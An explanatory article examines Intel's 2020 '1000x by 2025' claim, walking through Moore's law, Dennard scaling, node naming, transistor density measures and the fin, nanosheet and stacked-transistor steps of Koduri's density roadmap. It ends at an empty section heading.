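# Can chips improve a thousandfold in five years? The roadmap, its assumptions and the evidence

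## What does "a thousand times better" measure?

Since the 1960s, computers have become faster and cheaper as chip makers have fitted more transistors onto each piece of silicon. In August 2020 Raja Koduri, then chief architect of the American chip maker Intel, presented a path to fitting about fifty times more transistors into the same chip area, and closed the talk with "1000x by 2025". The press combined the two claims into a forecast that chips would improve a thousandfold in five years.

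Whether a thousandfold improvement was ever plausible depends on what was supposed to improve. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) compares computers with cars, whose performance includes acceleration, fuel economy and towing capacity. It concludes that no single measure covers all the uses people have for computers. This hardly mattered for several decades, because the main measures rose together. They stopped doing so in the mid-2000s, for reasons that begin with the transistor.

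### Transistors and transistor density

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on an electrode called the gate turns on or off the current through a short strip of silicon beside it, called the channel. Modern chips combine two types of transistor in a technology called CMOS. NMOS transistors conduct when their gate voltage is high, and PMOS transistors conduct when it is low. Two of each make a NAND gate, a small circuit whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. With enough NAND gates, a designer can build any digital circuit, including a whole processor.

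Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of a chip's footprint. If a chip has several layers of transistors, all of them count, so a second layer can double the density without any transistor getting smaller.

Transistor density is hard to express as a single number because different circuits on the same chip pack differently. The journalist Samuel Moore, in *The Node Is Nonsense*, gives about 100 million transistors per square millimetre for the "7-nanometre" chips in the smartphones of 2020. For the next generation he cites 286 million, but that figure comes from a block of pure memory made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for many others. On-chip memory (SRAM) is a regular grid of identical six-transistor cells and is usually the densest part of a logic chip. Ordinary logic is less regular and less tightly packed.

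Mark Bohr, in *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, proposed a standard measure for logic while he was a senior fellow at Intel. It takes the density of a NAND gate and of a scan flip-flop, a much larger circuit that stores one bit, and averages them in the proportions of a typical design:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

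Bohr wanted companies to report memory separately. Arm, the British processor designer, still gave up on a single figure because graphics chips, general processors and AI chips mix logic and memory in different ratios. A claimed gain in density therefore means little unless both measurements are of the same kind of circuit.

### Why a "5-nanometre" chip has nothing 5 nanometres long

Each generation of chip manufacturing, or process node, has a name that looks like a length. Until the mid-1990s, the name gave the length of the transistor's gate, which was about the same as half the spacing of the metal wires above it. Each generation cut both lengths by about 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, that roughly halved the area of a transistor and doubled the density.

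Then the measurements began to diverge. Chip makers shortened the gate faster than everything else, so the 130nm node had 70nm gates. Later the gates nearly stopped shrinking, while the numbers in the node names kept falling. Intel introduced its 22nm node in 2011 with the FinFET, a transistor whose channel is a thin upright fin. The gates were 26nm long, half the wire spacing was 40nm and the fins were 8nm wide. Bohr admitted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law* that he could not point to any one dimension that measured 32nm on the 32nm node.

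Companies also give comparable processes different names. WikiChip, an online reference on semiconductors, treats Intel's 10nm process as comparable to the 7nm processes of foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A smaller number in the name does not always mean smaller features. TechInsights' *Nanometer Nonsense* describes a "4nm" process, 4LPX, with the same dimensions as the "5nm" process 5LPE.

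Two physical distances are more informative than a node's name. The contacted gate pitch is the minimum distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the minimum distance between neighbouring wires. Their product is roughly the smallest area a transistor could occupy. The industry's 2020 roadmap put the two pitches at 48nm and 36nm for the 5nm node, which gives an area of 1,728 square nanometres. At most about 580 million transistors of that size would fit in a square millimetre, and TSMC's memory block reaches about half that density. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap, expected both distances to stop shrinking around 2029, leaving stacked layers as the only way to raise density further.

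### Moore's law

The best-known rule about transistor numbers began as a remark about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) observed that each component gets cheaper as more of them share one piece of silicon and one package, until larger circuits fail so often in manufacture that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the circuit size with the lowest cost per component was about 50 components. Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, estimated that this number had been doubling every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975.

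According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore based his projection on only five data points. It held up anyway, and in 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, which is what people now usually mean by Moore's law. The industry then planned around this rule, which helped make it come true.

Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes ten years even at the 1965 pace of one doubling a year. At the revised pace of one doubling every two years, it takes twenty.

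Moore's law is about the number of transistors, though many people think it also predicts speed. *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) defines it more broadly, as a doubling of performance and functionality every two years within a fixed cost, power and area. That definition was fair as long as smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy.

### Dennard scaling and its end

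Smaller transistors were faster and used less power because of a scaling method developed at IBM. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) describes how to shrink a transistor by dividing all its dimensions and voltages by the same factor and raising the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by that factor. The IBM group built transistors at two scales, a factor of five apart. After a fivefold adjustment of voltage and current, the small ones behaved much like the large ones.

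The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) works through the usual case, in which each generation shrinks transistor dimensions by a factor of 1.4. Twice as many logic gates then fit into the same area, each gate can switch 1.4 times as often, and each switch takes only about 0.36 times the energy. Multiplying 2 by 1.4 by 0.36 gives about 1, so the power per square millimetre does not change. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it meant that a new generation could have twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock with no more heat to remove.

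Dennard's group already knew that shrinking a transistor would not make it turn off more sharply, because the sharpness depends on temperature rather than size. A transistor turns on at a certain gate voltage, its threshold, but still leaks a little current below it. Lowering the threshold increases this leakage exponentially. Slides from the National Research Council (2011) put the minimum threshold for a good switch at 200 to 300 millivolts and the supply voltage at three or more times that, which implies a minimum supply voltage of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 volts.

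Chips reached this limit around 2000. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that from the 130nm generation on, the supply voltage fell slowly if at all. They also showed that the arithmetic had never quite described real processors, because power density had already risen about thirtyfold since the mid-1980s, chiefly because designers raised clock speeds much faster than the transistors alone would have allowed. Once the voltage stopped falling, designers could no longer do this, since a chip's power grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage.

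According to the National Research Council, the performance of a single processor grew about a hundredfold per decade until about 2004, after which the council expected it to double per decade. The council used clock speed as a stand-in for performance, which makes the drop look steeper than it was, because processors also got more done in each clock cycle. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University show that performance on standard test programs grew about 52% a year until 2003, then 23%, then 12% from 2011, and most recently 3 to 4%. The slowdown is severe on either measure. Transistor counts kept rising exponentially, and designers used the extra transistors for more processors per chip and for specialised circuits, which help only when a task divides into parts that can run at the same time.

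### The quantities that "performance" can mean

Since then, anyone comparing chips has had to choose what to measure. Transistor density is one option, but it doesn't measure how much work a chip does. The usual measure of work in AI and science is floating-point operations per second, where an operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A larger chip can do more of these without any advance in technology, so people also often divide by the chip's power draw or price.

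The rate of improvement depends on whether performance is measured per chip, per dollar or per watt. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Trends in machine learning hardware* that operations per second doubled every 2.3 years per chip, every 2.1 years per dollar and every 3.0 years per watt. Over five years that comes to about 4.5 times per chip, 5.2 times per dollar and 3.2 times per watt. The rate also depends on which chips are included. For the leading AI processors alone, Robi Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that operations per second per watt doubled every two years, which is an increase of about 5.7 times over five years.

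Another measure is the speed of a whole system. This can lag far behind the speed of its processors if memory, storage or network connections slow it down; the National Research Council gives web search as an example. It can also grow faster than processor speed, because the owner can buy more processors. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Measured in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, the record rose from 100,000 in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, although no chip tripled in speed in those nine months.

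The widest measure is the total computing power of all the AI chips in the world. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a doubling time of seven months for this as well, which would multiply the total by about 380 in five years if it lasted. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which adds to that total, has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024 according to Epoch AI. The world total can therefore grow hundreds of times larger in five years while the chips in it improve about fivefold. Most of the difference comes from people buying more chips.

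### Number formats and peak performance

The work done in one operation also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. FP64, the traditional choice for scientific work, uses 64 bits, while AI systems often use 16 (FP16), 8 or even 4 (FP4). Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so the shorter format is much coarser. But circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip.

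Chip makers usually advertise peak performance, the most operations per second that the chip could do in theory. Real programs get less because the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time, either waiting for data or with nothing to do. IBM's Power 7 processor could complete six instructions per clock cycle at its peak, but the National Research Council notes that such processors average slightly more than one on many programs.

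If halving the bits doubled a chip's speed, an imaginary chip with a peak of 100 trillion operations per second in FP16 would have a peak of 200 trillion with 8 bits and 400 trillion in FP4. A real FP16 program that kept the arithmetic circuits busy 40% of the time would reach 40 trillion. Anyone who compared the FP4 peak with that result would see a tenfold improvement, even though both numbers describe the same chip.

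One remedy is to multiply the peak rate by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does when it compares chips by price. The imaginary chip then scores 1,600 in all three formats, so the apparent gain from shorter numbers disappears. This measure may be too strict, since an AI model that works just as well with 4 bits does run faster. But the benefit depends on the task. Shalf warns that scientific programs may be unable to use the 16-bit and 8-bit circuits of AI chips unless programmers completely redesign the algorithms.

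Changes of number format account for a large part of the recorded gains. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reports a tenfold gain, on top of the regular trend, from moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying tables of numbers. Halving the bits would account for perhaps a factor of two, and the specialised circuits for the rest. A chip maker can take this step only once. Another such gain would require a still shorter format or a still more specialised circuit, and numbers cannot get much shorter than four bits.

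### The arithmetic of a thousandfold

Because growth compounds, a multiple is hard to judge without knowing the period. The table converts the relevant growth rates into common terms.

| Pace | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold in five years | 3.98x | 6 months | 1,000x |
| Fiftyfold in five years | 2.2x | 11 months | 50x |
| Doubling every year (Moore, 1965) | 2x | 12 months | 32x |
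| Fiftyfold in ten years | 1.5x | 21 months | 7.1x |
| Doubling every two years (Moore, 1975) | 1.4x | 24 months | 5.7x |

A thousandfold improvement in five years requires a doubling every six months. The familiar version of Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would give 5.7x over the same period, so other improvements would have to supply a further factor of about 177. A fiftyfold gain in five years would still outpace Moore's 1965 rate of a doubling every year. Over ten years, it would be only slightly faster than a doubling every two years and would not have shocked the industry.

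A multiple on its own cannot be right or wrong. To test any claim of a thousandfold gain, whether Intel's or a newer one, we need to know what is being multiplied by a thousand and per what unit.

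## What did Intel claim in 2019 and 2020?

Jim Keller presented the fiftyfold figure about a year before Koduri's keynote, in a September 2019 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, called "Moore's Law is Not Dead". Keller, a processor designer, was running Intel's silicon engineering group at the time.

### Keller asks for a hundredfold

Keller told his audience that he had asked a group of Intel engineers for a way to fit a hundred times as many transistors into each square millimetre. After about three weeks they came back looking glum, because they had only reached 50 times. He asked them to spend a couple more weeks on the problem, and they were still working on it when he spoke. A machine transcript of the talk posted on GitHub, *jim keller* (rencryptofish, 2021), has a garbled "250" where Keller first gives the figure, but PCGamesN's *Intel's Jim Keller*, written the same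 week as the talk, gives 50, and Keller used the same number later in the talk.

The number originally came from a three-week exercise. The engineers knew the technology well and some of the steps were already in development, but Keller gave no date, price or product for the whole path. The closest he came to a date was saying that the chip makers had all announced ten-year roadmaps for Moore's law.

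The path had five steps. Intel would first set the fins of its FinFETs closer together. PCGamesN reports a fin pitch (the distance from one fin to the next) of 24nm, which would give about a factor of three. Intel would then replace the fins with nanowires, thin channels surrounded by the gate, for another factor of two. Next it would build the NMOS and PMOS transistors one above the other instead of side by side. The last two steps would stack finished silicon, first as whole wafers (the discs on which a factory makes many chips at once) and then as single chips, or dies, placed on a wafer. Keller said Intel already bonded wafers and stacked dies, and that it was not clear how high the stacks could go.

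He also assured the audience that the top of a fin was still more than 100 atoms wide. That figure seems too high, because neighbouring silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so even the 8nm fins of Intel's 22nm node were only a few dozen atoms across.

Towards the end of the talk, Keller said Intel had "a roadmap to 50x more performance on 50x more transistors". His own figures make this doubtful for ordinary programs. He estimated that processors had become about 14,000 times faster since the days of 5-megahertz chips. Clock speeds had risen 840-fold over that period, to 4.2 gigahertz, so processors were doing only about 17 times as much work per clock cycle. The number of transistors in each core (one complete processor, of which a modern chip has several) had grown about a thousandfold. Asked after the talk about voltage and clock speed, Keller said his roadmap didn't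 include much improvement in either. This history suggests that, without a faster clock, a core with 50 times the transistors would be far less than 50 times as fast.

Keller's partial answer was that the poor return came from unpredictability. A processor running an ordinary program often has to guess which instruction or piece of data it will need next. Floating-point work is more regular, so he thought it could speed up in proportion to the number of transistors, and that AI work could do even better. Fifty times the transistors might then give fifty times the performance in AI, provided they can all run at once. The abstract of the talk, in insideHPC's *Moore's Law is Not Dead*, is more cautious than the talk. It describes diminishing returns in transistor performance and power, and presents architecture, software and new materials as the hoped-for sources of further gains.

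### The five steps in Koduri's keynote

Koduri gave a talk titled "No Transistor Left Behind" on 17 August 2020 at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on processor design. He began with the demand for computing. The computation used to train the largest AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, two landmark systems of the 2010s. It had doubled every 3.4 months, far faster than Moore's law.

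He first pointed to software as a source of improvement. One of his slides shows a multiplication of two large tables of numbers running 62,806 times faster after programmers rewrite it from Python, a convenient but slow language, into code tuned to the processor. Another shows that better software made the same model of Intel server chip classify images 285 times as fast in February 2019 as in July 2017. If a thousandfold claim counts software, a large part of the gain can therefore come from software, at least for programs that nobody has tuned yet.

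Koduri turned to transistors only after that. He quoted Keller's line that there was "still plenty of room at the bottom", an allusion to a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, and went through the five steps from 2019. The starting point was the FinFET of Intel's 10nm node. The table compares the factors on Koduri's slides with those reporters noted during the talk.

| Step | Factor on the slide | Running total on the slide | Factor in the press reports |
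|---|---|---|---|
| Finer fin pitch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nanowires | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Stacked nanowires | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Wafer-to-wafer stacking | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Die-to-wafer stacking | 2 | about 50 | 2 |

The exact product is 48, which Koduri rounded up. If Intel's 10nm process held about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, like the foundries' comparable 7nm processes, a 48-fold increase would bring the density to nearly 5 billion.

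The reports differ from the slides on the third step, stacked nanowires, for which the slide gives a factor of two. *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (Cutress, 2020), written live for the technology site AnandTech, gives a factor of three, as does The Next Platform's *Building A Better Machine For An AI World* (2020). Since two reporters have the same number, Koduri may well have said "three" aloud. But the slide is more reliable here, because its factor of two fits both its running totals and its result, while the factors in the reports multiply to 72, which is too high to round to 50.

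### Fifty in a decade, a thousand by 2025

Intel made separate claims about density and compute, with different timescales. Cutress noted at 5:19 pm that the density vision would play out "over the next decade or more", and at 5:37 pm he wrote "1000x in compute by 2025". The Next Platform also has the density steps taking a decade or more. Spread over ten years, the density increase is only slightly faster than the ordinary pace of Moore's law.

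Intel's other statements from the period also make it hard to read the density path as a plan for 2025. AnandTech's *Intel to use Nanowire/Nanoribbon Transistors in Volume ‘in Five Years’* reports when Intel expected to reach just the second step, nanowires. Counting from 2020, they would have only just reached volume production when the thousandfold improvement was due, with three more steps to go.

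Four days before the keynote, at a press event called Architecture Day, Intel (2020) presented a roadmap of its manufacturing processes that ended with "10nm Enhanced SuperFin", a refinement of the 10nm node where Koduri's path starts. The public roadmap therefore stopped before the first of his five steps. Stacking was a little further along, though still far from a processor that people could buy. In the second quarter of 2020, Intel finished designing a test chip with stacked memory, using hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon directly without solder.

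If Intel had completed all five steps by 2025 and every additional transistor had contributed its full share of performance, both very generous assumptions, performance would have risen by a factor of 48. A thousandfold improvement would have required another factor of 21 from something else. With only the first two steps, density would have given a factor of 6, leaving a factor of 167. A finer fin pitch alone would have given a factor of 3, leaving a factor of 333.

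Koduri's closing slide has the words "1000x by 2025", "plenty of room at the top", "plenty of room at the bottom", "performance" and "generality". By "the top" he meant software, and by "generality" he meant the range of programs a chip can run. He evidently intended software and chip architecture to contribute alongside the transistors, but the slide doesn't break down the thousandfold gain by source or give a unit for it.

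### A million cores on a whiteboard

Another sequence of slides combines the density path with several other multipliers, and it shows how easily a large number can grow out of a small one. Koduri had been discussing the needs of future online games with Tim Sweeney, the founder of Epic Games. They had in mind a virtual world that thousands of people or more could share at once. To illustrate how hardware companies think about such a request, Koduri worked out how to get from one core to a million:

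25 × 2 × 50 × 4 × 100 = 1,000,000

A die holds about 25 cores, so a package with two dies holds 50. The full fiftyfold density gain raises that to 2,500. Four of these packages on a board make 10,000 cores, and a hundred boards make a million.

Of the factors that multiply to a million cores, only the 50, for density, is a technical advance. The 25 is the number of cores on a die that Intel could already make in 2020, and the factors of 2, 4 and 100 come from using more hardware, 800 dies instead of one. Anyone who bought 800 of the 25-core dies in 2020 would have had 20,000 cores. Reaching a million without the density increase would have taken 40,000 dies, so density matters a great deal to the machine's size and cost.

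Even the factor of 50 comes partly from using more hardware. Its last two steps, worth a factor of four, stack additional wafers and dies on top of the first. The stacking counts towards density, but someone still has to make and pay for the extra silicon.

The calculation also assumes that cores stay the same size, so that fifty times the transistors means fifty times the cores. Because it relies on the full projected increase in density, Koduri's own timing would put the machine in the 2030s. In his slides, he describes hardware projects as moving from a whiteboard to a spreadsheet and then to a simulator, and this calculation is clearly at the whiteboard stage.

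Cutress's notes, written within a minute of the slide's appearance, shorten the sequence to 25 cores per processor, "with density, go up 100x", and then boards and racks. The 100 is the density gain multiplied by the two dies per package, so the notes count a doubling of silicon as part of the density improvement.

### From sensors to supercomputers

The best evidence of what Koduri meant by "1000x" is a pair of slides just before the end, called "From Sensors to Supercomputers", one for 2021 and one for 2025. Each shows four sizes of system, from sensors through "edge" devices, which work close to their users, to data centres. Flops are floating-point operations per second, and each prefix from tera to peta, exa and zetta is a thousand times the one before. The labels, matched in order of size, are as follows.

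| System | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | under 1 million neurons, milliwatts | over 1 billion neurons, milliwatts |
| Smaller edge systems | teraflops, watts | petaflops, kilowatts |
| Larger edge systems | petaflops, kilowatts | exaflops, megawatts |
| Data centres | exaflops, megawatts | zettaflops, gigawatts |

Every row improves by a factor of a thousand between 2021 and 2025, but only the first, sensors, does so on the same power. In the other rows, power also rises a thousandfold, so efficiency stays at a teraflop per watt. Keller had said in 2019 that the industry had just reached about that level. If the labels are taken at face value, the 2025 figures in those rows need no gain in efficiency over what he was already claiming.

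The labels are too coarse to support firm conclusions, since "megawatts" could mean one megawatt or several hundred. If the exaflop system of 2021 drew 50 megawatts and the zettaflop system of 2025 drew one gigawatt, efficiency would have risen fiftyfold and power twentyfold. That would be an enormous improvement in four years, but far less than a thousandfold gain per watt.

Koduri's spoken remarks match the first slide but do not clarify the second. The Next Platform quotes him describing a near-term range from a million neurons at milliwatts to "exaflops consuming megawatts in the cloud". He then called it "quite feasible" to widen the range to a billion neurons in the sensor and a zettaflop in the cloud, but the quoted passage gives no wattage for the zettaflop. "Feasible" is also a weaker claim than his closing slide, which gave a date without qualification.

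Koduri later described the target differently. In *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri*, Cutress (2022) asked him about Intel's new plan for a zettaflop supercomputer around 2027. Koduri said he had been talking for some time about the need for "1000x more compute, or 1000x performance per watt improvement", and mentioned his Hot Chips keynote, which he misdated to 2021. More compute and more performance per watt are very different targets. Starting from an exaflop at one megawatt, a thousand times more compute could mean a zettaflop at one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A thousand times more performance per watt would mean a zettaflop at one megawatt.

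The 2020 slides also didn't specify a number format or break the thousandfold improvement into factors, so a zettaflop in a very short number format would have satisfied them. Koduri confirmed to Cutress that the later plan meant a single machine doing a zettaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, and by then he had broken its thousandfold improvement into separate factors.

### How two claims became one headline

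Intel itself did not advertise a thousandfold improvement in chips. Intel's *Watch Raja Koduri's 'No Transistor Left Behind' Keynote at Hot Chips 2020* (2020) describes the talk as being about designing hardware and software together, and does not mention the figures 50 or 1,000. The Next Platform covered the density path at length, including its timescale of a decade or more, but not the line about 2025. Cutress reported both as separate claims.

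The forecast in the headlines was about the density path, but its number and date came from the closing slide. The mistake was easy to make because both figures came from the same talk, the thousandfold figure had no unit, and most people already thought of Moore's law as a law about speed. Keller had encouraged that view a year earlier, when he spoke of getting fifty times the performance from fifty times the transistors.

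The closest thing in Koduri's slides to the thousandfold improvement in the headline is the sensor, which goes from a million neurons to a billion while still drawing milliwatts. The slides don't include a processor that would do a thousand times as much work in 2025 as one bought in 2020, which is what a reader who believed the headline would have expected.

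## Can smaller and stacked transistors make chips twelve times denser?

The first three steps of Koduri's path change the transistor itself and would raise density by factors of 3, 2 and 2, or twelvefold in total. All three do this by shrinking the small standard circuits from which designers assemble a processor, so this section starts with the area of one such circuit.

### The area of a logic cell

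Designers build logic from a library of ready-made circuits called standard cells, such as the NAND gate. The cells in a library share the same height so that they fit together in rows. The gates of the transistors run up and down the cell at a fixed spacing, the gate pitch. The lowest wires run across it at the metal pitch, and engineers give a cell's height as the number of wires that would fit, called tracks. SemiWiki, a website on chip manufacturing, uses these quantities to compare processes:

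cell area = (number of gate pitches × gate pitch) × (number of tracks × metal pitch)

The fins run across the cell too, so its height can also be measured in fin pitches. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* calculates the density of Intel's 10nm process, where Koduri's path begins. A cell is eight fin pitches high, or 272nm at a fin pitch of 34nm. A NAND gate is three gate pitches wide, or 162nm at a gate pitch of 54nm. Its four transistors therefore occupy 44,064 square nanometres, a density of 91 million transistors per square millimetre. The scan flip-flop is larger but denser, at about 121 million. Bohr's 60/40 weighted average of the two is roughly 103 million, close to Intel's own figure of 100.8 million.

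### Moving the fins closer together

Keller's fin pitch is 24nm, compared with Intel's 34nm. That reduction alone would make cells 1.4 times shorter and raise density by the same factor, less than half the increase projected for the first step.

A fin pitch of 24nm is also an unremarkable target. In *Moore's Law*, Holt (2016), who then ran Intel's manufacturing, described fin pitch as a key measure of density and wrote that it had historically shrunk to 0.7 times its old value with each generation. One such step would take it from 34nm to almost exactly 24nm. If the gate pitch also shrank by the same ratio, from 54nm to 38nm, density would double, as it traditionally did in one generation. To triple density, Intel would also have to remove fins from the cell. Making room for six fins instead of eight would bring the total gain to 2.7 times, and making room for only five would bring it to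 3.2 times.

Intel had recently managed a gain of nearly this size. Mistry (2017), in *10 nm technology leadership*, showed that density rose 2.7-fold from Intel's 14nm process to its 10nm process, although the fin pitch shrank by only 19%. A smaller gate pitch and a shorter cell roughly halved the area. Two changes of layout supplied the rest. Intel placed the electrical contact to the gate directly above the working part of the transistor instead of beside it, which saved about 10%. It also put one unused "dummy" gate between neighbouring cells where there had been two, which saved about 20%. (The size of the gain depends on the starting figure. AnandTech's *Intel's 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* rates the 14nm process higher and arrives at 2.26.)

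Keller's factor of three is therefore best read as a generation and a half of shrinking in every direction, which he labels as fin pitch. That isn't absurd, given what Intel had just done. But Intel can't get the savings from those two layout changes again, and Mistry acknowledged that these larger jumps in density came more than two years apart.

### Contacts, wires and leakage

Keller was right that atoms were not about to run out, even though transistor fins were narrower than he said. At Intel's 10nm node, they were about 30 atoms wide and around 200 atoms tall. But other parts of the transistor stop shrinking before the atoms run out.

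The gate pitch has to fit the gate, an electrical contact and an insulating spacer on each side of the gate. In a test transistor that TSMC built with a 48nm gate pitch, the gate took up only about 15nm, and the contact and spacers took up the rest. A narrower contact has a higher resistance. A thinner spacer increases the capacitance between the gate and the contact, so the transistor needs more charge, and therefore more time and energy, to switch. Before 7nm chips were on sale, SemiWiki considered a 45nm gate pitch achievable for FinFETs. With that gate pitch, Keller's fin pitch and room for only five fins, a NAND gate would be 2.7 times as dense as in Intel's 10nm process.

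Wires have a similar problem. Copper needs a lining to keep it from spreading into the insulation, and this lining takes up a larger share of the wire as wires get narrower, so resistance climbs steeply. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) describes plans at imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chip makers, to start replacing copper with ruthenium, whose resistance rises less at small sizes. imec has made two layers of ruthenium wiring at a pitch of 16nm, with more than 80% of the test structures working. That pitch may be about as fine as the newest lithography machines can print in a single exposure.

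The third constraint is leakage. If the gate is shorter than about 10nm, electrons can tunnel through the channel even when the transistor is off. *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* (Koch and Patel, 2025) reports that Intel has built a transistor with a 6nm gate and a 3nm-thick channel that still turns off sharply. Many engineers had taken about 10nm as a hard limit for silicon. According to the journalist Lammers, electrons moved less easily in channels thinner than 3nm because they scattered off the surface.

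Intel's result weakens the case for a hard limit on gate length, but shortening the gate alone increases density only modestly. Cutting the gate in TSMC's test transistor from 15nm to 6nm would reduce the gate pitch from 48nm to 39nm and raise density by a factor of 1.2. The contact and spacers would still take up 33nm.

### Replacing the fins with nanosheets

A nanowire transistor's gate controls the current better than a FinFET's gate, which covers only three sides of the channel. Chip makers have settled on wide, flat channels called nanosheets (Intel calls them ribbons), which carry more current than round wires.

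Nanosheets save area in two ways. Better control of the channel allows a slightly shorter gate without more leakage. SemiWiki put the minimum gate length at about 13nm, against 16nm for a FinFET. The larger saving is in the height of the cell. A FinFET needs more fins to carry more current, and these stand side by side. A nanosheet transistor stacks its channels vertically, so one stack can carry as much current as several fins in a smaller footprint, as Intel (2025) points out.

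imec's *Logic CMOS scaling* gives a height of six tracks for the most advanced FinFET cells and five for nanosheet cells, which implies that nanosheets raise density by a factor of 1.2 at the same metal pitch. Reducing the gate pitch from 48nm to 45nm would bring the total to about 1.3. Doubling density through cell height alone would require a cell only three tracks high. Nanosheets don't make that possible because the NMOS and PMOS transistors still sit side by side with a gap between them, and the cell still needs room for the wires that connect them.

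Companies' reported gains are in line with this estimate. Koch and Patel give a density gain of more than 1.15 times for N2, TSMC's first nanosheet process. Intel's first, 18A, is about 1.3 times as dense as its predecessor, Intel 3. But 18A also moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, which frees space on the front for signals. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* attributes 8 to 10% of the density to this change. That leaves a factor of about 1.2 for the nanosheets and all other improvements, compared with the factor of two that Koduri's slide had for this step.

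### Building one transistor on top of the other

The third step removes the gap between the NMOS and PMOS transistors by stacking them. Engineers now call the result a complementary FET, or CFET. In *Complementary Field-Effect Transistor (CFET) Demonstration at 48nm Gate Pitch*, Liao, Yang and colleagues describe how TSMC builds one.

The process begins with a stack of alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. The silicon layers will become the channels, and the silicon-germanium is filler. TSMC etches the stack into strips, lays placeholder gates across them and cuts away the material between the gates. A filler layer in the middle contains more germanium than the others, so a chemical can dissolve it without removing them. Insulation then fills the gap and separates the upper transistor from the lower one.

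TSMC then grows the ends of the lower transistor, a PMOS, while a liner protects the sheets above. It covers these ends with insulation and grows the ends of the NMOS transistor on top. Finally, it removes the placeholder gates and the remaining filler and wraps the permanent gates around the sheets.

Another approach is to make the lower transistor first, then build the upper one on a new layer of silicon. The lower transistor has to survive the heat of making the upper one. IBM announced a PMOS transistor for this purpose that withstands more than 900°C, according to VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026).

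Stacking two transistors in the footprint of one usually less than doubles density, because the lower transistor is hard to reach. In an ordinary chip, contacts come down from above to both transistors. In a CFET, the upper transistor blocks this path, so the connection to the lower one has to run down beside the stack. Most logic circuits also need a vertical link between the two. These connections take up area that a side-by-side layout doesn't need, so Liao and colleagues expect a density gain of 1.5 to 2 times.

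Researchers have tried several ways to recover some of that area. One is to contact the lower transistor from the back of the wafer. imec has proposed a conducting wall along one side of each stack, to which either transistor can connect, but Koch and Patel note that imec had only simulated the manufacturing steps. Samsung and IBM made the lower transistor wider than the upper one, so that part of it sticks out and a contact can reach it from above, but the extra width uses up some of the area saved.

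Intel (2021) said it was aiming for a "30% to 50% logic scaling improvement" from stacked transistors, which could mean two things. If it means 30 to 50% more transistors per square millimetre, the gain is 1.3 to 1.5 times. But the same announcement also describes it as a 30 to 50% improvement in area, and a circuit that needs 30 to 50% less area is 1.4 to 2 times as dense. Koch and Patel put the gain at about 1.5 times. imec's figure of four tracks for a CFET cell, against five for nanosheets, gives only 1.25 times at the same metal pitch. A gain of about 1.5 times seems the most reasonable expectation, and Koduri's factor of two is at the top of the range.

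CFETs do work in the laboratory, and at gate pitches small enough for a commercial process.

| Presented | Company | Gate pitch | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Intel | 60nm | Stacked transistors with power and contacts on the back |
| December 2023 | TSMC | 48nm | Stacked transistors, over 90% of them working |
| December 2024 | TSMC | 48nm | Inverter, the simplest logic gate |
| June 2026 | Samsung | 42nm | Stacked transistors with three sheets each |
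| June 2026 | Intel | 45nm | Inverters with the PMOS transistor on top |

Intel (2023) presented its 60nm device as an industry first. TSMC's device from the same month had a smaller pitch, but its NMOS and PMOS transistors were made and measured on separate wafers, so no pair had yet worked together. TSMC took another year to wire a pair into an inverter. imec also showed a working CFET in 2024, with a contact from the back to the lower transistor (*Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*).

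CFET circuits are still tiny. EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025) reports that the programme for the December 2025 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), the main conference on transistors, listed TSMC's first CFET ring oscillator with 101 stages among its highlights. A ring oscillator is a loop of simple gates that engineers use to test a process. With one inverter per stage, this one would have about 200 transistors, whereas a processor has billions, nearly all of which must work.

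### Logic density since the keynote

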